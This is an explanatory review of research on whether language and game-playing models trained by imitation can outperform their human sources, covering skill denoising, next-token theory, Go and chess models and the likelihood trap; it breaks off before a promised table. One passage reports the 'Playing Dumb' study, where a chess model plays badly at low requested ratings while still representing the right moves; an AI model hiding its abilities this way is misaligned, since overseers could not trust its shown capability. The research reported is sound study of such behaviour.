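*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising". It also describes two other ways an imitator can outperform its sources: relying on specialists ("skill selection") and combining what different people know ("skill generalization").

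Selection doesn't assume that every expert answers every question equally often. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test divided equally between the two fields, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about everything, a model that copies them also scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, even at temperature 1. The model outperforms both because most of the text about each field comes from the expert in that field.

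For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s average score on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the text about $x$ that expert $a$ wrote. In words, people must tend to write more about the subjects on which they are better. In the example, the expression equals 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee success, since the model also has to beat whichever expert is better overall. It also fails for subjects that attract more writing from people who misunderstand them than from people who understand them.

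The experiments used simulated writers and a network of invented facts about fictional people, places and other things, so the models couldn't have learned the facts earlier. To test denoising, Abreu and colleagues gave each writer only some of the correct facts, replaced the rest with random errors, and trained GPT-2 on what the writers produced. With 100 writers who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' own.

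To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave each writer correct facts for only 1% or 10% of the whole network. With enough writers who mostly kept to what they knew, the model was almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy rose as the writers kept more strictly to their subjects. But the writers' wrong facts were apparently still random, so voting may account for part of this result. A harder test would have the non-specialists all repeat the same myth.

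A model that generalizes can answer some questions that none of its sources could. For example, one writer might know who composed a song and another might know where that composer was born, but neither knows both facts, so neither can say where the song's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples that combined facts known to a single writer. The model scored 34% on combinations that no single writer knew, compared with 20% for a baseline that exploited simple associations between names. Varying the phrasing of the separate facts raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

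The model could recall nearly all the separate facts, so the hard part was combining them. Writing out the intermediate step splits a question that nobody can answer into two answerable ones. A person could plausibly have written either step, though no single writer could have written both. The resulting answer can therefore be better than any individual source, even though none of its sentences is improbable.

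Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery". A model would seem to need something like it to find a method that no source contains any part of.

### Better on average means different on average

Lowering the temperature improves answers by making the model a less faithful copy of its sources. A model must copy people somewhat less faithfully to outperform them on a test that someone can check. A theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) helps explain why.

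A test reads the opening of a real document and a $k$-token continuation, written by either the document's author or a model, and returns yes or no. Cao and Vempala prove that minimizing the ordinary next-token loss over networks of a suitable size produces a model that no test up to a given size can distinguish from the training text. For each such test, the average rate of "yes" on the model's continuations differs from the rate on the original continuations by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, which the researchers choose in advance.

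The proof shows that any such difference would leave room to reduce the loss. Suppose some test tells the two apart, with an average difference of $\alpha$. We can then lower the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token by making the continuations that the test associates with the model less likely. For a difference of 10 percentage points over $k = 20$ tokens, that is 0.000125. This change requires a slightly larger network. So if training such a network no longer lowers the loss by that much, no test of the given size can find a difference of $\alpha$, whether or not anyone knows what the tests are.

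Cao and Vempala present the theorem as an explanation of why predicting one token at a time can produce coherent text. If the training text consists of correct derivations that a small network could check, the model will produce correct derivations too. But the guarantee also limits how good the model can be. Suppose the test is whether an answer is correct. If the people who wrote the training text are right 70% of the time and $\epsilon$ is 2 percentage points, the model must be right between 68% and 72% of the time. A model that is right 84% of the time could be distinguished from those people by checking enough answers.

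This difference is between collections of answers, so it may not show in any single one. In the chess example with scattered errors, a model that always takes the most likely move plays only moves that 40% of people would choose. An observer would have no reason to suspect a machine after seeing one move, but would notice after a thousand that the usual mistakes were missing.

The theorem covers only recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models. It compares continuations of real documents, so it doesn't apply to a prompt unlike anything in the training text. Its guarantee is also an average over all positions in the documents. If only one position in 1,000 contains a certain kind of question, getting all of those questions right instead of all wrong would shift the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. The theorem therefore guarantees little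 about rare questions, and nothing about qualities that a test of limited size can't recognize, such as the soundness of a very long proof.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In the ceiling argument, imitating a person means being like that person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objects in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that language models are trained on a different task. They are trained to predict what someone will write, and he argues that this can take more ability than writing it.

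One of his examples is a list where each line gives the product of two primes, then the primes themselves. To write the line "8,633, 89, 97", a person can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that predicts the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. With very large primes, the line is still easy to write, but next-token predictors will fail to predict it if factoring is as hard as most computer scientists think. Cao and Vempala use the same kind of example to show that some text is easy to generate but hard to predict from left to right.

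Other text is hard to predict for less mathematical reasons. The results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the experiment. An essay may have taken days to write, while a model gets a fixed amount of computation for each token. Even predicting human errors can require more than human ability, because it is harder to predict which mistake a particular person will make than to make it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who reproduces the errors of the person she plays, which doesn't mean that she is as error-prone as that person.

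Some readers of the essay accepted its conclusion but disputed the argument. One objected that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to what a real system with limited computation will achieve. Another pointed out that the difficulty of "being a human" doesn't stop at human ability either, since a more intelligent person does better at most things people try to do. Defenders replied that the essay claims only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. That claim seems right, and it is enough to refute the idea that pretraining must stop at the human level because people wrote the text, but it doesn't show how far any real model will get.

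Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't show that the model's answers will be better than people's. If the likely continuation contains a mistake, the model will reproduce it. His argument is about the ability needed to predict text, while the theorem of Zhang and colleagues is about the average quality of the text the model produces, so both can be true of the same model. Turning that ability into better answers takes a further step, such as a better prompt, a lower temperature or post-training.

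Several years ago, a language model could already predict text better than people and still write worse. In the experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-3 guessed the next token correctly almost twice as often as people did. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidate tokens and gave the probability that each was the real one. They did worse than even the smallest version of GPT-2, though probably partly because they had difficulty expressing probabilities as numbers. Yet people wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. For example, knowing how often an obscure surname appears in news reports lowers a model's loss but doesn't improve its writing.

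Jacobs and Grobol found that the match between the Pythia models and people's guesses levelled off as training went on, and declined at the longest training times.

In one case, though, superhuman prediction was directly useful. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested something close to Yudkowsky's point about results sections. They altered 200 abstracts from recent neuroscience papers so that each reported a substantially different result but still made sense. Neuroscientists then tried to pick the original from each pair. The researchers also compared each language model's perplexity on the two versions and counted the less surprising one as the model's choice.

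The option the models rated most plausible was correct 81.4% of the time on average, while the 171 experts chose correctly 63.4% of the time. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about the topic reached 66.2%. Base models did a few percentage points better than versions of the same models tuned for conversation, which suggests that the tuning slightly weakened the link between plausibility and truth.

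The altered abstracts might contain traces of the alteration that have nothing to do with neuroscience. But the models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they were apparently using the background and methods as well. Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none. A more important limit is that the models only had to choose between two results that someone else had written. A model that can pick the true result from a pair may still assign it a low probability among all the results it could write.

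This finding is consistent with the imitation ceiling. The researchers who ran the experiments knew the results, and no model beat them. The models beat experts who were trying to predict the results without running the experiments. Human text contains information from the world as well as human judgement, and a model can learn from that information even where the judgement is poor.

### Extrapolating to a wiser person

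In an interview in March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the ceiling argument to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the model might be able to extrapolate how they would behave.

When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from data about regular people. He argued that to predict text very well, a model has to learn what produces it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. Once it has learned how these lead to behaviour, it can combine them in ways that no actual person does. He said this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

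The argument drops the assumption that training covers every input, so it depends on how well the model generalizes. The two-fact questions of Abreu and colleagues test this on a very small scale. Their model generalized poorly until it wrote out the intermediate step. A model that can reason at length may therefore extrapolate much further than one that has to answer at once. Even so, it might extrapolate to a person who only sounds wise, because the data represents readers' ideas of how a wise person writes much better than it represents wisdom beyond human ability.

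Sutskever has since put less emphasis on size. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that another age of research would begin in 2026. This forecast is about where progress will come from, and it does not refute the argument about extrapolation.

### Learning from what happens

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training in which a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to get more reward), are the best-known defenders of the view that imitation limits how capable a model can become. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across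 many important topics, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are not in the existing data.

Silver and Sutton's main example is historical. A system that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One trained on text from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained on text from 300 years ago to Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton conclude that a system that cannot test its assumptions against the world will only repeat what people already believe.

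The example is weaker if the training text includes measurements. Nineteenth-century astronomers recorded a motion in Mercury's orbit that Newtonian mechanics couldn't fully explain. To predict their tables as accurately as possible, a model would need some correction to Newton's theory, even if every author in its training text accepted that theory. By Yudkowsky's argument, pretraining would reward finding the correction. The reward would be tiny because so few tokens depend on the correction. A model also can't learn from a measurement nobody has made, so Silver and Sutton's point holds wherever progress needs new experiments.

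They think training on human ratings imposes a second limit. If an expert judges a proposed action before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn strategies that the expert underrates. They recommend "grounded" rewards, which are based on the action's consequences. For health advice, the reward might combine a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. People can still supply a grounded reward. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

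Sutton took a stronger position in *Richard Sutton*, Patel's interview of September 2025. He said that language models learn what a person would say and can't predict what will happen. He also argued that they have no goal, so nothing in their training makes one reply right and another wrong. The neuroscience results count against a strict reading of the first claim, since comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two texts identified real experimental outcomes better than experts could. The second claim is close to the distinction between plausibility and quality, since the next-token loss doesn't measure correctness.

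Patel replied that imitation could still be a good starting point, because a model that has learned from people will get some answers right, and further training can reinforce whatever worked. Sutton rejected this as a general plan but allowed that mathematics is different, because there a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

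Patel and Sutton disagree about where to start, but both expect learning from results to take a system further than imitation would. Much of the disagreement about a ceiling comes from two meanings of "superhuman". The experiments with chess models and simulated writers show that an imitator can outperform every individual it learned from. Silver and Sutton are mostly concerned with knowledge that people don't have even collectively, which neither experiment tests. The achievements of current leading models don't settle what imitation alone can do, because developers train them on checked results as well as human text.

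AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by both imitation and trial and error. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs. The human proofs gave it a starting point, as Patel would expect, and the checker could reward a proof that no mathematician would have thought of. Human examples aren't always necessary even as a starting point, since the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games.

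## What do Go and chess show about human-like moves and strong moves?

Researchers can measure plausibility and quality separately in board games. A model trained on human games estimates how likely a person is to play each possible move, much as a base model does for tokens. Researchers usually summarize plausibility as move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a system's first choice is the move the person in the game played. Quality is how often the system wins, normally reported on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above another should score about 75% against them.

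### Two Go networks with the same design

AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself, with no human moves to copy. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses these outputs to examine 1,600 continuations, and it usually favours a better move than the network did. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimate towards the actual winner. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

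In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) tested two self-taught networks on professional games. For comparison, they also tested a network with the same architecture that they had trained on amateur games from an online Go server. The larger self-taught network had 40 blocks, which are groups of layers.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
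|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was the best at predicting professional moves but by far the weakest player. When both 20-block networks used search, the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting from random moves. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

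Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a qualitatively different strategy from people's, though the difference in prediction accuracy was only about five percentage points. A random move would match a professional's well under 1% of the time, and the smaller self-taught network reached 49% without seeing a human game. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from the same moves being good whoever plays them. Accuracy also counts only a network's first choice, so a network that ranks the professional's move a close second gets no credit.

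The larger self-taught network was stronger and agreed with professionals more often, closing 2.3 points of the 5.3-point gap with the human-trained network. It also trained for 40 days instead of three, so its size may not be the cause, and two networks are too few to show whether agreement would keep rising. In the corners of the board, where players follow standard sequences called joseki, agreement rose as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several sequences that professionals use, then fell as it began to play previously unknown variations instead.

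Both self-taught networks were also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but its table of results is clear.) All three networks had errors below 0.25, the error from rating every game as even. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers gave winner prediction only a hundredth of the usual weight when training the human-trained network, to avoid overfitting. That network had also trained on amateur games, where it predicted 60.4% of moves, so training on professional games might have raised its 54.3% accuracy on professional moves.

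AlphaGo Master became superhuman even though it started by imitating human games. It then improved through self-play, using the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and beat top professionals 60–0 online. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but its human start may not explain the defeat, because it also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a strong move that a person would be unlikely to play comes from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professional commentators were surprised, and some at first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. According to DeepMind, the program estimated a probability of about one in 10,000 that a person would play the move. About 325 points on the board were empty, so by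 this estimate a person was about 30 times less likely to play there than someone placing a stone at random.

AlphaGo could find the move because human plausibility only guided its search. To decide which move to examine next, the search in AlphaGo Zero picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)},$$

and earlier versions of AlphaGo used almost the same rule. Here $Q(a)$ is the average result so far of continuations that start with $a$, and $P(a)$ is the probability the network gives the move. $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a constant.

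Suppose the search has examined 10,000 continuations, 9,000 of them starting with a move that the network gives a probability of 50%. With $c$ equal to 1, the second term for this favourite has shrunk to 0.5 × 100 ÷ 9,001, or about 0.006. For an untried move with a probability of one in 10,000, the term is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. If the two moves have the same $Q$, the search now tries the unlikely one, and keeps returning to it if the results are good. A move's probability affects how soon the search tries it, but whether AlphaGo plays it depends increasingly on the results.

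### Does disagreement mean a mistake?

One could argue from the AlphaGo Zero figures that experts in complicated fields make suboptimal decisions at least half of the time. AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person and disagrees with professionals on about half of their moves, so on this argument professionals choose a worse move at least half of the time. Go has simple rules and quick feedback, which should make it unusually easy for people to master, so experts in more complicated fields would do no better.

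The figures don't support this, because they describe the network without its search. On its own, the 40-block network was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion. The full program, with search, was rated 5,185. Professionals were therefore disagreeing with a player of roughly professional strength, and these figures don't show how often they would disagree with the full program.

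Disagreement is also a poor measure of error, because a position can have several good moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found that the strongest versions they tested of two chess programs, Stockfish and Leela, chose the same move in only 47% of positions. If every disagreement involved a mistake, at least one program would be wrong in more than half of the positions, yet both are far stronger than people. A better measure would be how much each human move lowers the chance of winning. A professional who is ahead may reasonably choose a simple move that barely lowers it.

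The conclusion that people were far from perfect play in Go is still right, but AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record is much better evidence for it. Applying that conclusion to other fields requires a further assumption, because even a complicated field can contain many decisions that are easy to get right.

### Predicting ordinary chess players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's main experiment was in chess and trained a program without self-play. Their system, Maia, consists of nine networks, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players near that level. Maia plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to make, without search. Leela, like AlphaGo Zero, learns from self-play, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report that 12 million games are enough to take it from random moves to superhuman strength. The version of Stockfish they tested combined a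 very fast search with rules written by human experts.

The table gives the accuracy of selected versions on whichever group of players each predicted best.

| System | Aim | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Predict the human move | 50.8% | 52.9% |
| Leela | Win | 26.3% | 46.0% |
| Stockfish | Win | 39.1% | 41.1% |

Maia predicted people's moves better than much stronger programs did. But the strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish usually predicted them better than weakened versions did, even when the people were weak players. For example, Stockfish was generally best at predicting the moves of players rated 1100 when it searched at full depth, although it plays far better than they do. One exception was that Stockfish did worse when it looked five moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately) than when it looked only one ahead. Another came from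 a later test in *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), where a weak version of Leela had an average accuracy of 44.5% and the strongest 44.0%.

Weakened programs apparently make different mistakes from people. People play many good moves, and every system predicted these more accurately than bad ones. Prediction was easiest when one move was clearly better than the rest, such as recapturing a piece. A program built only to win will match people on such moves. Maia also predicted people's blunders more accurately than the other systems did, and a program built only to win is not designed to predict those.

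The strongest Leela, a superhuman program trained without human games, matched 63% of the moves chosen by the 1900-rated Maia, a model of good amateurs. It matched only 47% of the moves chosen by Stockfish, another superhuman program. Maia uses a version of Leela's network design, which may explain some of the similarity. Stockfish matched the same Maia on 46% of moves, about as often as it matched Leela.

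### Search and the strongest players

Search makes a chess program stronger, but it made Maia worse at predicting human moves. Letting the 1100 and 1900 versions look ahead lowered their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The move that looks best after calculation is a worse guess at what players at these ratings will do than the move that comes naturally.

Search has a different effect for experts. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model that treats a chess game as a text in which the moves are tokens. Search raised Allie's overall accuracy in predicting human moves from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the benefit was among players rated 2300 and above. Allie examines only about 50 continuations per move and estimates their value from the results of human games.

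In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) measured how much a move's quality helps predict whether a strong chess player will choose it. Matilda takes the 16 moves that a human-trained model rates most likely, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learns to adjust the probabilities. In fast games by people rated above 3000, this raised the accuracy of move prediction from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson also trained two versions that differed only in whether they used the evaluations. The evaluations reduced the loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900–3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000.

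In Go, the evaluations reduced prediction loss by about 2% for professionals and made almost no difference for amateurs. The reduction was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025. The earlier players could not have learned these moves from AlphaGo, so their agreement with the evaluations probably reflects their own calculation. As people get better at a game, the quality of a move becomes more useful for predicting whether they will play it. Human-like moves and strong moves still differ, though. When a chess player did not play Stockfish's first choice, the evaluations made the prediction about 4% worse.

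Weaker players may also be harder to predict simply because they are inconsistent. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves, the best result in the paper's comparison. Making the model larger improved accuracy several times more for strong players than for weak ones, for whom accuracy seems to level off at about 50%. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to weak players' inconsistency. If they are right, a better model of a beginner would still fail to guess about half of the beginner's moves, because much of what remains is chance.

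### Asking for a higher rating

A base model's answer depends on who seems to be writing, and a chess model can similarly infer how skilled a player is. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a model that received only the moves of each game, without the players' ratings. Its internal activity still distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 much better than an untrained network's did. Estimating skill helps a model predict the next move.

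Newer models take a rating as input, so users can choose the strength of play. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns a separate list of numbers for each. Its top category covers everyone above 2000, so users can't request a player better than those in the data. Allie instead learns one list for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and mixes them for ratings in between. For 2500, it uses 20% of the first and 80% of the second. Maia-3 does the same between 0 and 5000, so users can request ratings that no player has.

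A model can play below the level it is asked for even when its training data includes games at that level. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues asked Allie, a chess model trained only on human games, for a 2500-rated player's moves and always played the most likely one. It performed at about 2260 against opponents rated 2500. A strong player may calculate for minutes before moving, while the model has to produce the move in one pass. When Allie also searched, doing more search in positions where it predicted a person would think longer, it performed at 2528. It had still learned only from human games, so the shortfall came from too little calculation rather than a lack of better examples.

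There is less evidence about requesting ratings beyond those the training data covers well, and it is mostly discouraging. Carlson gave Maia-3 three positions and raised the requested rating from 2400 to 3200. The move probabilities changed only a little in an opening and an endgame. In a middlegame, the probability of the top move fell from 65% to 27%, a bigger change than Carlson thinks the training data could justify. The data was balanced across 100-point rating bands up to 2600, with a single band for all higher ratings, so the model had little basis for distinguishing a 2700 player from a 3200 one. The experiment measured probabilities, not playing strength, so requesting a higher rating might still have improved play in other positions.

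*CHSM8 (2026)* tests whether a chess model can follow requests in ordinary language. The model could follow descriptions of playing style, but it played equally well whether the researchers asked for strong play, the play of someone rated 800, or deliberately bad play. None of the descriptions in its training data were paired with weak play, so it had never learned what such a request meant. Some of Zhang and colleagues' models outplayed the players they were trained on, but they did so through low-temperature sampling and could not be asked to play at a particular rating.

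A model asked to play at a very high rating may also predict a chess program's moves instead of a human's. Before filtering, 76–98% of the moves that Carlson collected from Lichess accounts rated above 3000 came from declared chess programs or from accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, many of which were presumably cheating with an engine. A model that learned from unfiltered games would be right to predict a program's moves at that rating. Hubinger and colleagues predicted something similar for text, that asking for high enough quality makes an AI the likely author.

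Asking a model to play at a low rating can also hide what it can do. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected positions in which Maia-2 blundered at a low requested rating but found the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating, so Maia-2 evidently still represented the threats when it played like a beginner.

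Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into moves. At requested ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The test used only positions where the model already found the best move at its highest setting, so the retraining only recovered an existing ability. Still, the result is clear evidence that a bad move can be a model's most plausible output even when the model has most of what it needs to find a good one.

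### Imitating an engine instead of people

Imitation can produce much stronger play if the source is stronger. DeepMind's 2024 chess model learned to reproduce the evaluations of the Stockfish engine. It estimates the value of every legal move and plays the best one, without looking further ahead. In tests by Monroe and colleagues, its largest version solved 94.2% of a set of chess puzzles.

DeepMind's chess model reached grandmaster level by learning to imitate Stockfish's evaluations, but it is still weaker than Stockfish, which searches vast numbers of positions before each evaluation. A network with a fixed amount of computation can reproduce only some of the results of that search. The model learned a fast approximation of a superhuman program's judgments, so its strength is weak evidence of what imitating people can achieve. It does show that the quality of the source and the computation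 available for each move can matter more than whether a system learns by imitation.

### From moves to written answers

Self-play can improve a system without any human judgement because games have an undisputed final result. Proof checkers provide something similar in mathematics, but most questions people ask a language model have no equivalent. If a system's answers to those questions differ from human answers, they may be better or simply wrong, and there is no final result to show which.

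Games also offer few choices at each step. Monroe and colleagues use 20 as a conservative estimate of the number of legal moves in a chess position, and *CHSM8* reports that a random legal move would match a top player's 5.8% of the time. In Carlson's positions, even the moves played by people rated above 3000 were among the human-trained model's 16 most likely moves 99.7% of the time. With so few alternatives, a strong move has a good chance of being fairly plausible. Written answers can differ far more. A probability of one in 10,000 is remarkably low for a single move in Go, but the ordinary eight-token sentence about mathematical cases had a probability of about one in 30 million. Two excellent answers to the same question will rarely match word for word, so move-matching has no direct equivalent for whole answers.

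Finally, a Go move works whether or not anyone understands it. Lee Sedol did not have to follow the reasoning behind move 37 for it to help AlphaGo win. A written answer usually has to make sense to its reader, so a good one has to somewhat resemble what people write. An answer as unfamiliar as move 37 would need an explanation in words that people can follow.

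## Is the most probable text the best text?

A model's mode, the single most probable complete text, is not always its best answer. Researchers who have searched for the mode, or for texts close to it, have found repetitive stories and empty translations. But sharpening, which shifts a model towards texts to which it already assigns high probability, makes it considerably better at mathematics and programming.

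### The likelihood trap

In the best-known measurement for prose, *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 passages that differed widely in their probability under GPT-2. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell as probability increased further. The main experiment used 30-token passages, for which −58 is an average of about 14% per token. The turning point is approximate because each plotted rating is an average over only five passages.

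One prompt was the start of a news report about the Atlanta Falcons football team. A sensible continuation about one of the team's players had a log-probability of −74. Another continuation was far more probable, at −14, but after a few words it repeated the prompt. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, the next word is easy to predict, so further repetition gets a high probability. A continuation of a different prompt had a log-probability of −229 and was mostly garbled names. The researchers called the drop in quality among the most probable texts the "likelihood trap".

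Fewer than 0.5% of the texts that GPT-2 produced by ordinary sampling lay beyond the turning point. Sampling therefore rarely produces these texts, but searching for the most probable text leads directly toward them.

### Empty translations

The most probable text can be bad even in translation, although a sentence has far fewer good translations than a prompt has good stories. Translation systems have often used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once and drops the rest. Widening the beam brings the result closer to the most probable translation. According to a survey, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), Koehn and Knowles found in 2017 that a wide beam made translations worse by favouring short ones. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable translation, and found that it was often an empty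 text.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives a probability of 0.1% to ending the translation before writing anything, and that a good translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 60%. The good translation's probability is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000, so the empty text is about 27 times as probable. A model that samples will still write something 99.9% of the time, because the remaining probability is spread over a huge number of possible translations.

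*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023) points out that even a perfect model of its training data could have the same fault. If one in 1,000 sentences in the data has a blank where its translation should be, a perfect model gives an empty translation a probability of 0.1%, and every possible translation of a long sentence may be less probable than that. The most probable human text can therefore be bad, and predicting human text better won't fix this, though cleaner data might.

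Yoshida and Goyal also used exact search to find the most probable text of a given length. These texts were more fluent and relevant than the modes found without fixing the length, so length was a large part of the problem. But LLaMA-7B still had several kinds of bad mode even when the length was fixed.

### How much information good text carries

The most probable outcome of a random process can be very different from its usual outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 10²⁸ different sequences contain exactly 60 heads, so a real run of 100 tosses will have roughly 60 heads and almost certainly won't be all heads. Similarly, a text made only of the most expected words is unlike anything people write.

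The problem also occurs outside language. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reviews earlier work in which image models gave higher probabilities to images unlike their training data than to images like it.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to text quality in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They measure a text's information as its negative log-probability, so predictable text carries little. They hypothesize that readers find a text human-like when its information is close to the model's entropy, which is the average information in the model's own samples. Text with much more information is hard to follow, and text with much less is dull.

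They tested this on stories and news summaries from models of GPT-2's generation, using several methods to choose each token. Texts whose information was within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than other texts, and the worst-rated texts tended to carry much less information. However, several of the methods search for probable text, so many of the low-information texts probably came from them and may have shared other faults, such as repetition.

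Meister and colleagues treat human-likeness as necessary but not sufficient for high-quality text. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem, for example, can carry an ordinary amount of information.

### Does prose improve with scale?

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* looks for a related fault in base models newer than GPT-2, with up to 72 billion parameters. If a model matched human writing exactly, the average information per token in its own text would equal its loss on human text, a property the paper calls entropy calibration. In practice, a model's text starts out close to calibrated but becomes less predictable as it gets longer, because the model has to continue from its own odd choices.

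The researchers had models from four families continue Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. In the newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the trends imply that a model ten times larger would have about 26% less of this error on prose and 55% less on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on prose.

To explain the gap between prose and code, the researchers use a simple model in which text goes wrong as soon as it includes a token that appeared only once in training. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. The chance of producing a token seen only once then changes with the number of training tokens $m$ in proportion to

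$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

In prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. In the code tested, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so eight times as much data halves the chance. The predictions roughly match the measured trends, but the explanation is still tentative because there are only three datasets.

Even a large base model therefore writes prose that is too random at temperature 1, and some shift towards more plausible tokens should improve it. Instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, also makes text more predictable. In the largest models it makes text too predictable, and such text tends to be repetitive. These experiments measured entropy rather than readers' ratings, so they don't show where the likelihood trap would begin for a current model.

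In theory, one can correct the excess randomness without making the model worse at predicting human text. The paper cites a 2020 proof by Braverman and colleagues that this can be done by raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power and then rescaling. Researchers have since used the same operation to improve models' reasoning.

### Raising a whole text to a power

The power distribution gives a text $y$ the probability

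$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for the power. At a power of 1, nothing changes. Higher powers shift probability towards texts that were already likely, and at very high powers the model produces only the mode.

Low temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but separately for each token. Suppose a model can write only three texts: "ab" with a probability of 45%, and "ba" and "bb" with 27.5% each. The table compares a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability, with a power of 2, which squares each text's probability.

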